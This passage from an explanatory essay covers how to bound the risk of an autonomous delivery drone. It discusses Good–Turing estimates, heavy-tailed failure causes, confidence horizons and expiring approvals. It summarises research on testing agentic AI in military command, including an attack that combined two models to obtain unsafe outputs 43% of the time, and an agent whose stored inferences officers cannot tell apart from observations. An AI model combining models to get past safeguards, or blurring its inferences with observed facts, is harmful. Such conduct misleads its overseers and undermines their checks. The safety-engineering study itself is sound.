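The 3,000 landings provide a bound on misses but no estimate of how likely the drone is to meet a new type of condition. To estimate that, the testers can classify each encounter by type, such as "gust on a dry pad" or "signal loss beside a tall building". Suppose they have classified 2,000 encounters, and 40 types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is 40/2,000, or 2%.

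This is because 40 of the 2,000 encounters were of a type that occurred only once. Each of those 40 would have been new if it had come last. If the order of encounters is random, the last one had about a 2% chance of being new, and the next has nearly the same chance.

The algebra gives the same answer. A type with probability $p_i$ occurs exactly once in $n$ encounters with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives

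$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

which is the probability that encounter $n$ is of a type absent from the first $n-1$. The testers don't need to know how many types exist.

Alan Turing developed Good-Turing estimation while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, treating kinds of program behaviour not yet seen like undiscovered species.

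The 2% is an estimate and could be too low. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) gives an upper bound that adds a margin of $(2\sqrt2+\sqrt3)\sqrt{\ln(3/\beta)/n}$ to the estimate and holds with confidence $1-\beta$. With 2,000 encounters and 95% confidence, the margin is about 21 percentage points, so the upper bound is about 23%. This bound covers every possible distribution of types and is usually far too pessimistic. According to *STADS*, the plain estimate performs close to the best available in practice.

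A more serious problem is that the estimate depends on how the testers define the types. If they distinguish only wet pads from dry ones, no type will have occurred just once and the estimate will be zero. If they record the exact garden, wind speed and height of the sun, every encounter will be unique and the estimate will be 100%. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) describes a similar problem with driving data, where finer categories may each contain only a few scenarios. The testers should define the types before they count, based on what could change how the drone should land.

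The estimate also does not account for severity, since a purple fence and a pad hidden by glare both count as one new type. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no error has appeared, Good–Turing also gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes one, because the first error would be something new. For the drone, that bound is 2%, 20 times as high as the bound from the 3,000 landings.

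Testers who care about types above a certain frequency can instead calculate how many encounters they need to observe. For a 95% chance of meeting one particular type that occurs once in 1,000 encounters, they need about 3,000 encounters, or about 7,600 for the same chance of meeting all of 100 such types. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses this approach to judge whether a set of highway recordings is large enough. The approach does not cover rarer types.

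### When the estimates stop applying

Both estimates assume independent encounters. If the 3,000 landings took place in only 30 gardens, and the garden largely determines whether the drone succeeds, the testers have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. The drone might then fail in up to 9.5% of gardens. Failures can cluster strongly, as Waymo's 13 freeway events on three days show.

The estimates are also valid only if conditions stay the same. If a tenth of the landings in a new city are on roof terraces, which the drone has never encountered, at least a tenth of its first encounters there will be new, regardless of the old estimate. The bound on misses would not apply there either.

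After a software update, the bound on misses no longer applies. The Good–Turing estimate may still hold if the types describe only gardens and weather, but not if the new version flies different approaches and so encounters different situations. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) warn that updates and changing surroundings can undermine the usual assumptions of independence and a constant failure rate.

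They also warn against using coverage to estimate risk. Passing a test in every listed type of condition is not enough to determine a drone's miss rate, which depends on how often each type occurs in service.

The records may also be too coarse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. If the log counts failures without distinguishing the two, even a deliberately cautious analysis can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. For the drone, four logged failures could be needless climbs, which are only a nuisance, or missed warnings that could injure four people.

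### The heavy tail

Suppose two fleets of drones each miss one landing in 1,000. In the first fleet, ten conditions cause all the misses, and each condition causes one miss in 10,000 landings. In the second, 10,000 conditions cause the misses, and each causes one in 10 million landings. Each fleet makes a million landings and misses about 1,000, and its engineers then fix every condition that caused a miss.

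The first fleet will almost certainly have met all ten conditions, so fixing them ends its misses. The second will have met about 950 of its 10,000, and fixing those lowers its miss rate by less than 10%. Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail, meaning that very many conditions, each too rare to matter alone, together account for much of the risk.

Phil Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks public roads are like this. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may therefore never make the cars safe enough. Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that rare conditions are often new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should respond differently to a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign than to a construction worker holding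 up a stop sign on a pole. More cars in more cities will meet more such cases, and retraining does not always fix them. Koopman expects robotaxis to need remote human assistants for a long time, although assistants also make mistakes, as one did with the school bus in Austin.

Koopman argues mainly from examples and does not measure how heavy the tail is. An operator can roughly estimate this by applying Good–Turing to the causes of failures. In the second fleet, about 905 of the 1,000 misses would have a cause seen only once, so the chance that the next miss has a new cause would be roughly 90%. In the first fleet, it would be close to zero. This works only if the engineers identify each cause correctly.

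The number of faults fixed is much weaker evidence of safety, because a team could fix hundreds of faults that rarely cause failures and barely improve safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

### Prior confidence and staged release

If there are too many rare conditions to find by flying, other evidence is needed as well. Bayesian methods combine such evidence with test results. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, compare this approach with using test results alone for self-driving cars. With test results alone, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than the average US driver. If the assessor is already 90% sure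 that the cars are a hundred times safer than the average driver, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough.

When testing produces few or no failures, a Bayesian assessment depends heavily on the prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that statement.

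But someone still has to justify the 80%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests justifying it with the record of similar systems, formal verification and failure-free simulation. None of these fully answers the heavy-tail argument, because a simulation leaves out whatever nobody has modelled. An assessor who takes that argument seriously should start with less confidence.

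Bishop and colleagues also make the claim smaller. They ask how much further a system can operate before the chance of a mishap becomes too high, and call this the confidence horizon. Let $P$ be the prior confidence that the drone has no dangerous fault at all. After $n$ clean landings, the chance of another $kn$ clean ones is at least

$$\min_{0\le x\le 1} \frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,x}$$

where $x$ is the chance that a faulty drone would have got through the first $n$ landings. The minimum picks out the worst kind of fault, one rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. Applied to the drone's 3,000 clean landings, the values published by Bishop and colleagues for 95% confidence are:

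| Further landings | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 600 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 82% |
| 15,000 | 92% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

The clean landings provide much of the evidence needed to justify a short extension, but to justify 300,000 more landings, the operator would have to be almost as sure before the test as after it. This supports releasing the controller in stages, with each clean stage justifying a somewhat longer one.

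A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If the prior confidence supports five times as many more landings as the fleet has already made, then after one clean year a fleet of constant size can fly for another five years. A fleet that has been adding drones at a steady rate, and continues to do so, can fly for only about another 17 months.

The weak point is $P$, the confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues do not expect $P$ to be high for a car in general use on public roads, and they use the method there only as an approximation in early trials. If the tail is heavy, $P$ is close to zero for the drone as well. Staging still limits how many people an unknown fault can affect, but it doesn't make the early landings safer for the customers who receive them.

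Clean landings by an earlier version may still provide some evidence about the current one. Salako and Muhammad mention methods for carrying evidence across a software change, assuming the new version is an improvement. The operator would have to test that assumption for a retrained network.

### Limiting what the approval covers

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, consider AI agents that choose their own sources and tools, remember earlier work, and help commanders plan and direct operations. These agents are even harder to model than the drone. From a review of 240 testing practices, the researchers identified eight common assumptions that are less reliable for such agents. One is that test evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change to the system.

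In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent maintains a picture of activity at sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own earlier inferences along with the observations, and the officer taking over can't tell them apart. These stored inferences also change how the agent behaves, but its software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't support broad claims about such systems, but that narrower claims are possible as methods mature. The drone's operator could take five steps based on their proposals.

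The first option is to narrow the operating domain, for example by forbidding landings on wet pads in low sun. Little evidence is lost, because removing the 60 wet landings leaves 2,940 and hardly changes the bound. However, the operator must be able to tell beforehand that a pad is wet, and Waymo's freeway restrictions did not keep its cars out of every closed lane. Limits should also fit the situation. *When and How Severely* found that a single limit on sensor noise was needlessly strict in four of six driving scenarios.

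Next, the operator can release the drone in stages, with a fallback ready at each stage. The operator should also make narrower claims that a test can disprove, such as "misses fewer than one in 1,000 dry pads in gusts below 8 m/s" rather than "lands safely". It should not extend a claim about one component to the whole system. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two AI models, although each model alone produced them for less than 3% of such requests.

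Somebody also has to own the remaining risk. This should be a named person with the authority to ground the fleet, and preferably not the person whose bonus depends on the number of deliveries. Finally, the approval should expire on a set date or after a set event. An approval for the drone might read:

> Version 12 may land on registered dry pads in this city, in gusts up to 8 m/s, with at most 20 drones. The head of flight safety is accountable for the remaining risk. Approval ends on 31 March, after 3,000 landings, or on any change to the network, camera or city, whichever comes first.

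For agents that change without an update, Richard and colleagues suggest also ending approval when monitoring detects a large enough change in behaviour. One way to detect such a change is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, give it a sample of the inputs that the system in service receives, and compare their responses.

Many of the proposed methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command, where an enemy may deliberately create situations that the tests left out. The drone's operator has an easier task, since the uncertainty there comes from wind and sunlight rather than an enemy. Nobody has settled how much an agent's behaviour must change before its owner should retest it or return to an earlier version. The researchers inferred the weaknesses in current testing from descriptions of systems and methods, without running operational tests.

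### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who has to approve the drone should ask for:

- the acceptance criterion, the reasons for it, and proof that the operator set it before the test
- the number of landings and misses for each software version and condition, the number of different gardens, and every test that the operator stopped or restarted
- the rules for classifying conditions, the number of types seen once, and how often new types have appeared since the last release
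- independent confirmation of where the drone landed, at least for a random sample
- results on unseen variants of each repaired fault, and any recurrence in service
- the limits of the approval, its owner and expiry, and a record of a drill in which the owner grounded the fleet

The operator should also decide in advance which results would end the release. A single miss need not end it, because a drone that meets its limit of one miss in 1,000 landings may still miss occasionally. The release should end if there are four misses in the first 1,000 landings, since a drone exactly at the limit would have only a 1.9% chance of four or more. The operator should ground the fleet immediately after any serious injury, regardless of the number of misses.

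The operator should also reverse the release if the log proves unreliable, even if nobody is hurt. Suppose another customer sends a photograph of the new version in a flower bed, and the log again records a perfect landing. One miss would be tolerable, but this one shows that the log can't distinguish a miss from a success, so the operator no longer knows that all 3,000 landings were successful. If independent photographs confirm only a random 300 of them, the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. The operator should ground the new version until enough confirmed landings support the original bound.
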